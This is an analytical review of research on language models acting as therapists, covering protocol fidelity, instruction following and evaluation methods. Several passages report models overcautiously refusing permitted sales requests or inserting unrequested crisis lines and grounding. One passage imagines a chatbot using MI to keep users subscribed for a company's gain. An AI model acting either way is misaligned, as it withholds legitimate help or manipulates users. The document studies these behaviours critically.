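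Like good therapists, the models often reflected clients' needs and strengths. When a client spoke of changing an unhealthy behaviour, GPT-4 reflected the client's strengths 6.5 points more often than the average therapist. A therapist following motivational interviewing (MI) would favour this response to change talk. But the models overused such reflections in general, exceeding even the high-quality therapists, so a habit of praising people could explain the result just as well as attention to what the client had said.

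By 2026, the models in Baldo's study taught too little and asked too much. When they continued clinicians' sessions, they planned next steps about as often as the clinicians did. Better models may explain some of this change, but the two studies also used different therapies, categories and prompts, and prompts can matter a great deal. When Chiu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ask more about experiences, the share of such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, although the other three models did not reliably change as instructed. Baldo told the models in the prompt that a single question with no preamble was an acceptable turn, which may well have encouraged them to ask questions.

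In both studies, the models relied heavily on a few moves and used them when a clinician would probably have done something else. The moves differed between the studies, and neither study supports a fixed list of things that language models do wrong in therapy. The complaint that models constantly give advice no longer holds for these three models, at least when the prompt keeps their replies brief.

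### Generated exposure and CBT sessions

Prolonged exposure prescribes more of the session than MI does, which makes departures from the method easier to spot. While the client recounts the trauma, the therapist should ask them to rate their distress about every five minutes and keep the recounting going for 30 to 45 minutes. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions with 200 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the therapist's and the client's parts.

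The generated and real sessions had similar readability scores, 89.2 and 88.1, and speakers took turns in nearly the same pattern. But turns averaged only 23 words in the generated sessions, compared with 69 in the real ones, where clients sometimes spoke at length about what had happened to them.

The researchers also marked departures from the protocol in the generated sessions, and a licensed psychotherapist reviewed their annotations. One therapist says "That's a really powerful insight" in the middle of the exposure, which invites the client too early to step back from the memory and reflect. Another takes over telling the client's story, a third allows the client to avoid the target of the exposure, and a fourth uses the distress ratings incorrectly. BN and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate typical faults and didn't count them, so the examples don't show how common these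 faults were.

BN and colleagues found significant differences between the real and generated sessions on measures of how the therapist handled avoidance and guided the exposure. They describe the very small p-values as strong alignment, but a small p-value means that the two sets differ by more than chance would easily explain. They don't give average scores for these measures, so we also can't tell whether the generated therapists did better or worse.

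A later paper, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), summarises the comparison as showing significant differences in distress monitoring and session structure. The annotated examples support this, but the closest statistical measure in the original study, the change in the client's distress ratings over the session, did not differ significantly (p = 0.073). The safest conclusion is that readability and turn-taking are very poor indicators of whether a therapist is following the protocol.

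*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how emotional language rises and falls in real and generated CBT sessions. The researchers collected 76 CBT videos from public sites, kept the 58 that dealt with the three most common problems, and matched them with 580 dialogues from CACTUS, a collection written by language models. They used a dictionary to score each word for how pleasant, intense and in control it sounded, then averaged the scores over a moving window of ten words.

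The real counsellors varied more in pleasantness and intensity than the generated ones. This would fit with their adjusting to the client from moment to moment, but people's speech may also be less even than generated text. The generated counsellors were close to the real ones on other measures, such as how quickly their language returned to its usual level after an emotional shift. The generated clients were less realistic and recovered faster than real ones.

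Wang and colleagues also emphasise that the emotional course of a generated session did not match that of a real one. For the pleasantness of the counsellor's language, the average correlation between the two was only 0.04. But the correlation between one real session and another was just 0.004, because real clients have different problems and their sessions take different courses. A low correlation with real sessions therefore does not indicate poor quality. The correlation between generated sessions is more informative. It was 0.14 for counsellors and 0.22 for clients, which is weak but suggests that generated sessions follow a common pattern more than real ones do.

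### Speech, text and disagreement among clinicians

Most of these comparisons compare typed therapy with spoken therapy, which could account for some of the differences. *Mind Companion* reports that at emotionally important moments, human therapists' replies averaged 30 words, while the averages for three models ranged from 33 to 84. The human average would have been lower if the researchers had not left out the shortest human replies.

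Like language models, people write long, tidy therapist turns when they script a session instead of conducting one. Jha and colleagues used handcrafted sessions in which a psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines. These typically had 12 therapist turns of about 20 words, whereas real sessions had about 64 turns of 11 words.

The medium also affects the count of moves. Baldo's classifier labelled a lone "okay" as shared understanding, which must have raised the clinicians' score for reflection and lowered their share of questions. If 20 of every 100 clinician turns were only an "okay", questions would make up 27.4 of the other 80, or 34%, which is still far below the models' 64.4%.

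The text medium is a less likely explanation for the shortage of exercises, because the models continued exercises in writing without difficulty, even though some are awkward to run by text. Clinicians who also work by text would be a fairer baseline. In the Limbic trial, licensed therapists typed their side of live sessions, so its transcripts could provide that baseline if someone labelled the moves in them.

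A more fundamental objection is that clinicians disagree about the right response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by language models to messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on what they were rating, and it was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Averaging their scores would therefore produce a standard that none of them holds.

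Clinicians sometimes agree more than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of how the chatbot handled suicide risk, and their agreement was 0.77. It may be higher partly because they judged whole conversations, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists judged isolated replies. Neither study asked clinicians what the therapist should do next, so neither directly measures how much they disagree about that choice.

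This objection is strong when applied to a single turn. A model that asks a question where the clinician started an exercise has not necessarily made a mistake, since another good clinician might have asked the same question. The objection is much weaker when applied to a pattern across 40 clients. Therapists may disagree about which clients needed to practise a skill and when, but few CBT therapists would conclude that almost none of the clients did.

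The disagreement also makes the turn-level results hard to interpret. With tools, at least one of a model's four replies matched the clinician 63% of the time, but each session had only one clinician. If several clinicians continued the same transcripts without seeing the original therapist's replies, researchers could calculate how often they matched the original and one another. If clinicians given four attempts also matched the original only about 63% of the time, the models would already be choosing moves about as well as this test can measure. But if clinicians matched it 90% of the time, much of the gap between the models' 63% and a perfect score would be due to the models rather than to disagreement among clinicians.

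## Whether instructions to use a method change behaviour

A developer who wants a chatbot to do CBT usually starts by instructing it to. This can work only if the model knows what CBT involves, and exam results suggest that even small models do. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 220 multiple-choice questions derived from CBT licensing exams for social work students. Mistral answered 75% correctly, Gemma 3 80%, GPT-OSS 90% and DeepSeek-R1-8B 96%.

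DeepSeek had the best exam score but was among the weakest models in conversation. Human experts rated the appropriateness of its replies to simulated clients at an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for Gemma 3. They classed two-thirds of DeepSeek's replies as validation or reflection and only 7% as Socratic questioning.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to DeepSeek. Gemma 3 and Mistral had a more elaborate prompt in the conversations that the experts rated, and DeepSeek did better than Mistral when GPT-5.1 rated them. Four models are also too few to show that knowledge makes no difference. But a model can evidently get nearly every exam question right and still be mediocre in dialogue. Quiz scores seem more informative about human therapists, judging by the study that Muse and McManus cite.

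### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam might reveal less about a model than about a person. Exams work for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can use the concept. Models may go wrong in ways that people don't. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly identifies the word as not rhyming.

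Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common this is by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example under certain constraints and at editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether an example was genuine. The researchers report this as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.

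*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The objection has some force in psychotherapy, where explaining guided discovery is much easier than doing it. The post also criticises the doubling, but it halves all three failure rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only one. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

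Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones apply rules much better. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a study of abstract puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B reached 63% accuracy, while the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B reached 10.5%. But the models often failed to apply a rule consistently across ten test cases of the same puzzle.

Larger models can also include relevant information in their reasoning without using it in their answers. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot definitions that researchers had falsified. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted one that left out an essential element, even though its written reasoning supplied that element. It may have read the definition generously, as a colleague would, but the missing element didn't affect its answer.

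Sometimes a prompt is enough to make a model use what it knows. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small models on short stories about people who lack some information. Llama 3.1 8B identified what the person believed 99.4% of the time but predicted what the person would do only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. When the prompt included a reminder about the person's mental state, accuracy at predicting the action rose to 63.2%.

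Giving Llama solved examples raised the accuracy of its predictions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on a related task, judging the person's behaviour, from 26.2% to 14.0%. Similarly, an instruction to do CBT could get a model to ask for evidence, which the instruction mentions, without helping it recognise when the client has given enough.

### How far guidance moved three small models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether such instructions change behaviour, using 14 client problems from the CBT videos that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had collected. GPT-4o-mini played the client for ten turns. In the guided condition, the therapist model received a breakdown of the client's message into triggers, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours, along with related clinical terms and descriptions of three strategies. It wrote one reply that validated and reflected the client's feelings, one that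 used Socratic questioning and one that offered an alternative perspective. It then scored all three and sent the one with the highest score. In the baseline condition, it replied without these steps. This part of the study did not include DeepSeek.

To measure how much the guidance changed each reply, they devised a score that they call the Protocol Leverage Force:

F = w × D² / (d + e)

- w is the weight of the chosen strategy, which is higher when the model clearly prefers it to the others.
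- D is the change in distance to the client's message when the guided reply replaces the default one.
- d is the distance between the guided reply and the average of the model's default replies.
- e is how far the default replies move when the researchers merely reword the baseline prompt.

A program measures the distances by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Texts that say similar things in similar words are close together.

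If the model gives its chosen strategy a weight of 0.5, the guided reply is 0.1 closer to the client's message than the default reply, and d + e is 0.35, then F = 0.5 × 0.1² / 0.35 = 0.014, or 1.4%. The actual averages were similar, at 1.18% for Gemma 3, 1.26% for Mistral and 1.34% for GPT-OSS. Sinha and colleagues conclude that guidance shifts the models slightly but cannot overcome their underlying bias.

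F can be small even when the guidance changes a reply a lot, because D is a fraction and the formula squares it. If the model were completely confident (w = 1), the reply moved 0.3 closer to the client's words, and d + e were 0.7, F would still be only 13%. F is not a share of anything, so a value of about 1% does not mean that the guidance changed 1% of the models' behaviour. F also falls when a reply departs further from the default and nothing else changes, because d is in the denominator. In the first example, a larger d that doubled d + e to 0.7 would halve F to 0.7%.

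In one published case, F is only 1.6%, but guidance changes the reply considerably. A client asks how they can be wrong about their coworkers when they are the best employee the company has ever had and make no errors. By default, Gemma 3 praises the client's confidence, then suggests that even talented people have blind spots and that the client's perspective may be affecting how they see the situation. With guidance, it asks whether the client can remember any feedback that suggested room for improvement. Padesky would regard this change from supplying an interpretation to asking for evidence as a major difference.

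A more basic problem is that F depends on how similar the texts are, not on what the therapist does. Validation tends to repeat the client's words, while a good question often introduces something new. When GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 chose validation, their replies moved significantly closer to the client's message, and when Mistral chose Socratic questioning, its replies moved significantly further away. Squaring D removes the direction of the change, so F rises in both cases. Similarity to the client's language is also a poor sign of good therapy. On a separate measure, all three models stayed closer to the client's language than the human therapists in the recorded sessions did.

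### Which strategies the models chose

The strategies that the models selected are easier to interpret than F. Each model chose one for each of 140 turns.

| Model | Validation and reflection | Socratic questioning | Alternative perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 90 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 | 30 | 109 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 115 | 25 | 0 |

Sinha and colleagues write that all the models remained biased towards validation, but Gemma 3 chose Socratic questioning in 78% of its turns. The models favoured different techniques. Socratic questioning sounds more like CBT, but a model that almost always asks questions may be responding no more closely to the client than one that almost always validates. Gemma 3 offered an alternative perspective only once in 14 conversations. It may have been leaving clients to find their own, as Padesky recommends, or it may never have moved on from asking questions.

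The labels may also be wrong. Eight reviewers read one conversation from each model and rated how strongly each strategy appeared in each reply. GPT-OSS had labelled most of its turns as validation, but the reviewers rated Socratic questioning as strongly present 61% of the time and validation only 46% of the time. If that conversation was typical, GPT-OSS's labels were a poor guide to what its replies did.

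The reviewers could keep the reply the model had selected or choose one of the two it had rejected. They kept Gemma 3's selection 57.5% of the time but Mistral's only 22.2%. In 58.7% of their ratings for Mistral, they preferred a reply that Mistral had written but rejected. This suggests that Mistral could often produce a suitable intervention but had trouble choosing when to use it.

This finding is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on which reply to use was between 0.02 and 0.12, barely above chance. Some were clinicians or psychologists in training, but others were industry practitioners, and one was a professor of computer science. They agreed somewhat more on whether Socratic questioning was present (0.43 for Mistral and 0.35 for Gemma 3), so recognising a technique is apparently easier than deciding whether it was the right one.

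The benefit of guidance was clearer in automated evaluations. In a preliminary study, GPT-5.1 rated 5 to 7 percentage points more of each model's replies as appropriate with the full guidance than without it. A simpler version, in which the model reasoned about the strategies without writing three separate replies, produced gains of 3 to 11 points. These gains are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the simpler version fails to change behaviour. The models tested had 7 to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The only evidence from a larger model is a single reply that GPT-5.3 gave without instructions, which told a user "It just means you've learned to protect others" and then moved on to solving the problem.

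### Instructions that made GPT-4 ask questions

Larger models have responded more strongly to instructions, as GPT-4 did when Chiu and colleagues told it to ask more about clients' experiences. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a more detailed prompt, which described a professional therapist and explained automatic thoughts and the downward arrow technique, in which the therapist keeps asking what a thought would mean if it were true. They also told GPT-4 to reflect and normalise the client's feelings rather than offer solutions.

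The researchers gave GPT-4 clients' messages from 366 recorded conversations and checked whether each reply was of the same broad type as the human therapist's (a question, reflection, solution, normalising remark or explanation). With a plain prompt, GPT-4 rarely asked questions, and its replies matched the therapist's type in 16% of cases. With the CBT prompt, more than half of its replies were questions, and the match rose to 43%.

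The instructions clearly changed what GPT-4 did, but they may not have made it more responsive to the client. Of the 7,669 therapist turns, 3,927 were questions, so a program that always asked a question would have matched the therapists 51% of the time and beaten the instructed model. When the turns were classified more finely, into 13 types, GPT-4 with the CBT prompt matched 21% of them, but always asking about the client's experiences would have matched 37%. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it saw only the client's latest message and couldn't know whether the client had already answered a question.

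A smaller test offers better evidence of responsiveness. One simulated client with post-traumatic stress was reluctant to talk and said they weren't sure they were ready. With the CBT prompt, GPT-4 replied "Whenever you are ready" and stopped asking questions, even though most of the prompt was about how to ask them. With the plain prompt, it said it was an AI and asked another question. Kim and colleagues point out that the downward arrow technique can expose clients to painful beliefs before they are prepared, so holding back was part of using it well. But the evidence is a few example conversations, and the client stated their reluctance outright.

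For *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues worked with five mental health professionals to write instructions and ten example dialogues for GPT-4. The chatbot was supposed to explore the user's negative thought, help the user evaluate it, and then help replace it. For the second step, the researchers suggest, for example, asking whether the user has concrete evidence that others would find them weird, which is almost what Padesky would ask the client at the party. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 had 95 conversations with the chatbot, and four other professionals read the logs.

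These professionals found that the chatbot kept to the steps, asked Socratic questions and held a natural conversation. They also found that it asked leading questions, gave advice, evaluated users' answers, misread some cues and was too positive. By asking a leading question, a chatbot can nominally complete the evaluation step while telling the user what to conclude. The chatbot showed adherence with poor competence, much as Iftikhar and colleagues found in their CBT sessions. The study had no uninstructed version of the chatbot, so it can't show how much the instructions helped.

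### Retrieved guidelines

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant guidance before each reply, so a developer doesn't have to put the whole method in a prompt. For *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) collected 26 short tutorials by therapists on topics such as setting goals and checking the client's mood. At each point in 17 role-played CBT sessions, the program found the three passages most relevant to the last three turns, and the model used them to write the therapist's next line. GPT-4o scored the results on six CTRS items. The table shows the average of the six scores, on a scale from 0 to 6.

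| Therapist | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Human therapists | 3.6 | – |

The four smallest models scored lower on every item when given guidelines. GPT-4o-mini improved on collaboration, guided discovery and focus but declined on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness. Bedi and colleagues suggest that retrieval helped so little because the models already had enough knowledge of CBT.

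The drop may simply come from missing context. Without guidelines, the models received the session history, but with guidelines they received only the last three turns. A model that lacks the earlier conversation will seem less understanding, however good the guidelines are. The study therefore can't show whether the guidelines themselves were useless or harmful.

The published examples suggest that guidelines can also mislead small models. In one session, a client who hasn't eaten all day says they were busy studying for exams. With guidelines, Mistral asks what might make it difficult to talk to their father this week, and Qwen mentions possible conflict with the family over the holidays. The client mentions neither in the excerpt, so the models may well have taken these details from the tutorials and attributed them to the client, instead of applying the principle being taught.

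The models' best results should also be read with caution. Without guidelines, Mistral and Qwen scored 3.9 for guided discovery, while the human therapists scored 3.4. The models could have been better at helping clients reach their own conclusions, or GPT-4o could be giving too much credit for questions. On a separate scale from 0 to 2 for exploring the client's feelings, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.94 and the therapists 0.91. Bedi and colleagues consider this much probing excessive, and it resembles the habit that Baldo and colleagues found in newer models.

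### Choosing a strategy before writing

Guidelines describe what a therapist might do, but the model still has to choose which one applies. *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that choice a separate step. A model first reads the conversation and picks one of eight strategies, such as listening, guiding the client to say more, summarising how events, thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, or reframing a thought. It then receives the definition of that strategy and writes the reply.

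Gemini 2.0 Flash generated 9,688 CBT conversations for the study, with a strategy attached to each of the counsellor's turns. The researchers measured how much the models' replies overlapped with the counsellor's in these conversations. When the models chose a strategy before replying, GPT-4o's score on BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.7 to 6.4, and Gemini's own score rose from 9.1 to 13.2. Scores rose for all 11 models, although the five that had been fine-tuned on the conversations gained about one point or less. Asking a model to criticise and revise its reply reduced the overlap, partly because the revisions concentrated on adding empathy.

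These gains show that the replies became more like another language model's, which doesn't make them better CBT. Gemini probably improved most because the target replies were in its own style. Before fine-tuning, the models chose reframing and new thoughts too often and tended to neglect listening and guidance. Reframing and new thoughts are the most recognisable parts of CBT, so a model that had learned the method mainly from descriptions could be expected to overuse them. Fine-tuning brought the models' choices of strategy closer to those in the generated conversations.

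Two of the examples come closer to showing functional adherence than the overlap scores do. In one, the client has said little about a belief, but the model without the extra step asks in a single reply for evidence about it and for a new way to see it. With the extra step, the model only asks about the reasons behind the client's feelings. In the other, the client has already described the negative thought, the feelings and the resulting behaviour. The model without the extra step asks about them again, while the model with it summarises how they form a cycle. In these examples, choosing first led the model to ask a question when information was missing and to summarise when it wasn't. The researchers selected the examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

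In live conversations with 20 simulated clients, the fine-tuned Ministral 8B chose a strategy before each reply and outscored GPT-4o on CTRS skills. The clients' negative-feeling scores fell from 3.49 to 1.97 with Ministral and to 2.10 with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had neither the fine-tuning nor the strategy step, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Adding the strategy step to fine-tuned models barely improved their overlap scores, which suggests that most of Ministral's advantage came from training.

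Offering the moves as tools, as Baldo and colleagues did, also makes a model choose before it writes. The choice can still be poor, as Mistral's choices in the study by Sinha and colleagues show.

### Motivational interviewing for selling

A method also includes rules about when not to use it. In 2016, a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it persuade customers to buy. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed motivational interviewing, responded publicly that nobody should ever use it to sell products or to get people to do something for the provider's benefit. They called such uses unethical because the conversation is for the client's wellbeing.

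Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, tested whether five models would respect this rule. On a 22-item test of MI knowledge, the models scored from 73% (GPT-3.5) to 95% (GPT-4o). The researchers then asked each model to help use MI to sell five harmful products, such as cigarettes and alcohol, and five neutral ones, such as diamonds and phones. They worded each request three ways, for a total of 30 requests per model.

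All five models gave sales advice every time the product was neutral. Of the 15 requests about harmful products, GPT-4 refused all 15, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each refused 14, Llama 3.1 refused 11 and Llama 3.2 refused 8. When GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 refused, they usually explained that selling the product would go against the purpose of motivational interviewing (MI). They stated this principle for cigarettes but didn't apply it to diamonds, where it holds just as well. General training against promoting harmful products would explain this pattern better than an understanding of MI would.

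Kong and Moon then added an instruction to reflect on the purpose and ethical use of MI before answering, without mentioning selling. For neutral products, GPT-3.5 now refused 11 of the 15 requests, GPT-4o 10, GPT-4 7 and Llama 3.1 5, while Llama 3.2 still refused none. As with the reminders in Saxena and colleagues' study, some models had the relevant knowledge but needed a prompt to use it.

One objection is that the models were answering questions about MI, not acting as therapists, and many people would see nothing wrong with advice to listen to customers before selling them a phone. The test is also a poor guide to current models, since the newest of the five, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. But the same problem could arise in therapy. A company could tell its chatbot to use MI and also to keep users subscribed. The chatbot could then use excellent reflections to draw out a user's own reasons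 for staying, and score well on the MITI for a change that benefits only the company.

### Instructions over a whole session

Most of these tests were short. Kim and colleagues ended their simulated conversations after four exchanges, and users of the cognitive restructuring chatbot sent an average of 7.6 messages per conversation. Sinha and colleagues stopped at ten turns because models follow instructions and track context less well in long conversations, a claim they support with a 2025 benchmark study by Jia and colleagues. A model that follows its instructions for ten turns may not follow them for 64, the typical length of the real MI sessions that Jha and colleagues used.

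Instruction drift is a model's gradual departure from an instruction during a conversation. One plausible cause is that the system prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads as the conversation grows. Another is that the model reads its own earlier replies, so if it reassures the client a few times early on, it may keep doing so.

The same process could help a model keep using a method. In the study by Baldo and colleagues, models readily continued exercises that a clinician had begun. Twenty turns of good Socratic questioning might therefore do more than the system prompt to keep a model using that method. If so, the first few turns would matter a great deal, and short tests would be more informative than they seem.

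Drift is hard to measure in therapy because a good therapist's behaviour should also change during a session. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid offering solutions and taught it to ask for the thoughts behind the client's distress. If it were still doing this after 60 turns, it would have followed its instructions perfectly, but a CBT therapist would normally have moved on by then to summarising the client's answers, asking what the client made of them and agreeing on something to try before the next session.

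## When the method conflicts with a model's default style

When a client says that their dog died this morning, a CBT therapist, a motivational interviewer and a kind stranger would all start with sympathy. A model that does the same might be following a method or answering as it always does. To find out which, researchers need cases where a method requires a response that a kind person would normally avoid, such as letting a frightened client stay frightened.

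Suppose that 95% of the models that follow their method would offer sympathy about the dog, and so would 95% of those that only imitate it. We then couldn't use sympathy to tell the two groups apart. But suppose that during exposure therapy, 80% of the followers would keep a frightened client focused on the memory, and only 10% of the imitators would. That reply would be eight times as common among followers, so it would be evidence that a model follows its method.

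### Calming a client in the middle of exposure

In a 2026 paper on AI safety training, BN and colleagues tested four models at such moments. Each model wrote the therapist's next reply at 250 points in *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (2025), a collection of synthetic prolonged exposure sessions. GPT-5.4 sorted the points into four levels of severity. Three automated judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) then scored the replies from 0 to 1 on six criteria. Acknowledgment means the reply recognises the client's distress. Protocol fidelity means it fits the current phase of prolonged exposure, and therapeutic appropriateness means it is broadly what a therapist following the protocol would say. The other three criteria cover false reassurance, crisis resources and advice to contact emergency services.

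Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini scored at least 0.89 for acknowledgment at every level of severity, while GPT-OSS dropped from 1.00 to 0.61. Fidelity scores started lower than acknowledgment scores and fell much further.

| Protocol fidelity | Routine (12 points) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
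| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

In one example, a client is reliving a car accident. The car has stopped spinning and faces oncoming traffic, and the client is frozen and shaking while someone shouts to ask if they are okay. The reference reply, as the protocol prescribes, is "SUDS level?" SUDS stands for subjective units of distress, the client's own rating of how bad they feel. The question lets the therapist monitor the fear without drawing the client out of the memory.

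Qwen instead tells the client that they are safe in the room and asks for a slow breath. Gemini asks them to notice their feet on the floor and mentions a crisis line. Both replies interrupt the treatment, though either might help someone having a panic attack at work. Sonnet tells the client that it is right there with them and that freezing makes complete sense. It doesn't ask for a rating either, but it lets the client stay in the memory, and all three judges rated the reply appropriate.

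The models' most common problem was directing the client's attention back to the present, which BN and colleagues call premature grounding. The judges flagged it 173 times for GPT-OSS, 162 times for Qwen and 139 times for Gemini. In another 49 cases, Gemini treated the client's memory as a present emergency. It told a client who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The models also inserted crisis lines or emergency services into the exercise in 274 cases, 139 of them from Gemini and 2 from Sonnet. These appear to be counts of judges' verdicts, so one reply could be counted up to three times.

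Sonnet scored best of the four, averaging 0.90 for appropriateness near crisis, while the others scored between 0.48 and 0.62. But it didn't follow the protocol closely. When a client relived a sexual assault, Sonnet told them that the shame belonged to what had happened and not to who they were. One judge pointed out that therapists using strict prolonged exposure save such interpretations for afterwards, yet the reply got full marks for appropriateness. BN and colleagues also consider the phrase "you are safe" a violation of the protocol, but it appeared in about 34% of Sonnet's replies, compared with 1.6% for GPT-OSS, the weakest model. The frequency of soothing phrases is therefore a poor guide to which models the judges thought were interrupting the exposure.

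### How much the exposure results show

The drop to zero is based on six points. With three judges, each model received 18 verdicts on fidelity at that level, so Sonnet's 0.11 means two favourable verdicts and GPT-OSS's 0.06 means one. The paper also reports Sonnet's appropriateness at imminent risk as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. If the lower figure is right, Sonnet did about as badly as the other models.

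The label "imminent risk" is doubtful too. BN and colleagues define it as acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the hostage memory has this label even though the client expresses neither in the published excerpt. GPT-5.4 may have treated a vivid memory as a present danger when it sorted the points, much as Gemini did when it replied.

The comparison between the 57 points with distress and the 175 near crisis is more reliable. Fidelity was lower near crisis for all four models, by 0.07 for Sonnet and by 0.16 to 0.24 for the rest. Severity alone may not explain even this drop. Clients are probably most distressed during the exposure, when the protocol leaves the therapist the least freedom, so an ordinary supportive reply would break more rules then than at the start of a session.

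The judges agreed far more about the replies' warmth than about their quality as therapy. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.87 for acknowledgment, 0.61 for fidelity and 0.27 for appropriateness, and it was no better than chance for false reassurance. Appropriateness scores averaged 0.52 from Opus and 0.90 from GPT-5.4. After reading the cases where these two disagreed, BN and colleagues concluded that Opus had scored the replies as part of an exposure exercise and marked down those that interrupted it, whereas GPT-5.4 had scored them as ordinary supportive conversation. No clinician rated the replies, so the researchers' own reading is the only basis for choosing between the two judges.

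The judges also saw one reference reply for each point, written by a model trained on the protocol. A judge who has just read "SUDS level?" might mark down "Stay with it, what happens next?", even though a human therapist could reasonably say it. The right question also depends on timing, because therapists ask for a distress rating about every five minutes. The description of the car accident already gives the client's distress as 8. If the client had given that number a minute earlier, asking again would have been a mistake.

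The most serious gap is that BN and colleagues report no system prompt for this part of the study, and nothing in their account of the method indicates that they told the models they were delivering prolonged exposure. If they didn't, the results describe the models' default style when they enter a therapy session halfway through, and don't show that the models would ignore the protocol if told to follow it.

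### A CBT exercise with a mention of self-harm

In the second part of the study, the models did have a system prompt, which told them to stay in the role of therapist, use Socratic questioning and leave out crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. Each of 146 exercises gave a client's situation and an unhelpful thought, and the model had to write a challenge to the thought and a more balanced alternative. All four models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 overall. The task is easier than guided discovery because the model supplies the balanced thought that Padesky would want the client to find.

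BN and colleagues then rewrote 29 exercises about everyday matters such as housework and sleep so that the client first mentioned something more serious, like thoughts of self-harm. Qwen and Gemini did the exercises as before and never added safety content. Sonnet usually did the exercise too, but it often began by acknowledging the client's mention of self-harm and ended by checking on them. Its score for avoiding unnecessary safety content fell from 0.99 to 0.61. GPT-OSS completed only 71% of the work, down from 92%, and some of its replies stopped mid-sentence. BN and colleagues attribute this to the model avoiding distressing content, though a limit on reply length could have the same effect.

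Their view that Qwen and Gemini are the models to emulate here is hard to accept. A therapist who hears that a client has been thinking about hurting themselves and goes straight to the client's beliefs about housework has missed the most important thing the client said. The guidance that Baldo and colleagues wrote for their models rules out challenging a belief when the immediate priority is safety or basic emotional support. Sonnet did the CBT work and also responded to the disclosure, which looks closer to competent therapy than what the scoring rewarded.

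The two parts of the study also don't show the same failure, although BN and colleagues say they do. Qwen and Gemini often interrupted exposure but were unaffected in CBT. Sonnet was the best at exposure but the most likely to add safety content in CBT. A simple explanation is that Qwen and Gemini inserted crisis lines when they had no reported instructions and stopped when the prompt told them to, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

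### Whether training causes the conflict

BN and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training that developers also use to make models safer. This is plausible, since raters may well reward comforting replies, but the study compares four finished models that differ in size, training data and much else. Isolating the cause would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which had received this training.

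The nearest thing to such an experiment comes from motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor whose client argues against changing should respect the client's position but keep discussing change. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, distinguish between failing by giving in and dropping the subject and failing by confronting the client with arguments or lectures. They trained three small open-weight models on pairs of replies, making the good reply more likely and the bad one less likely relative to the original model. In one version, all the bad replies confronted the client, and in another they all gave in.

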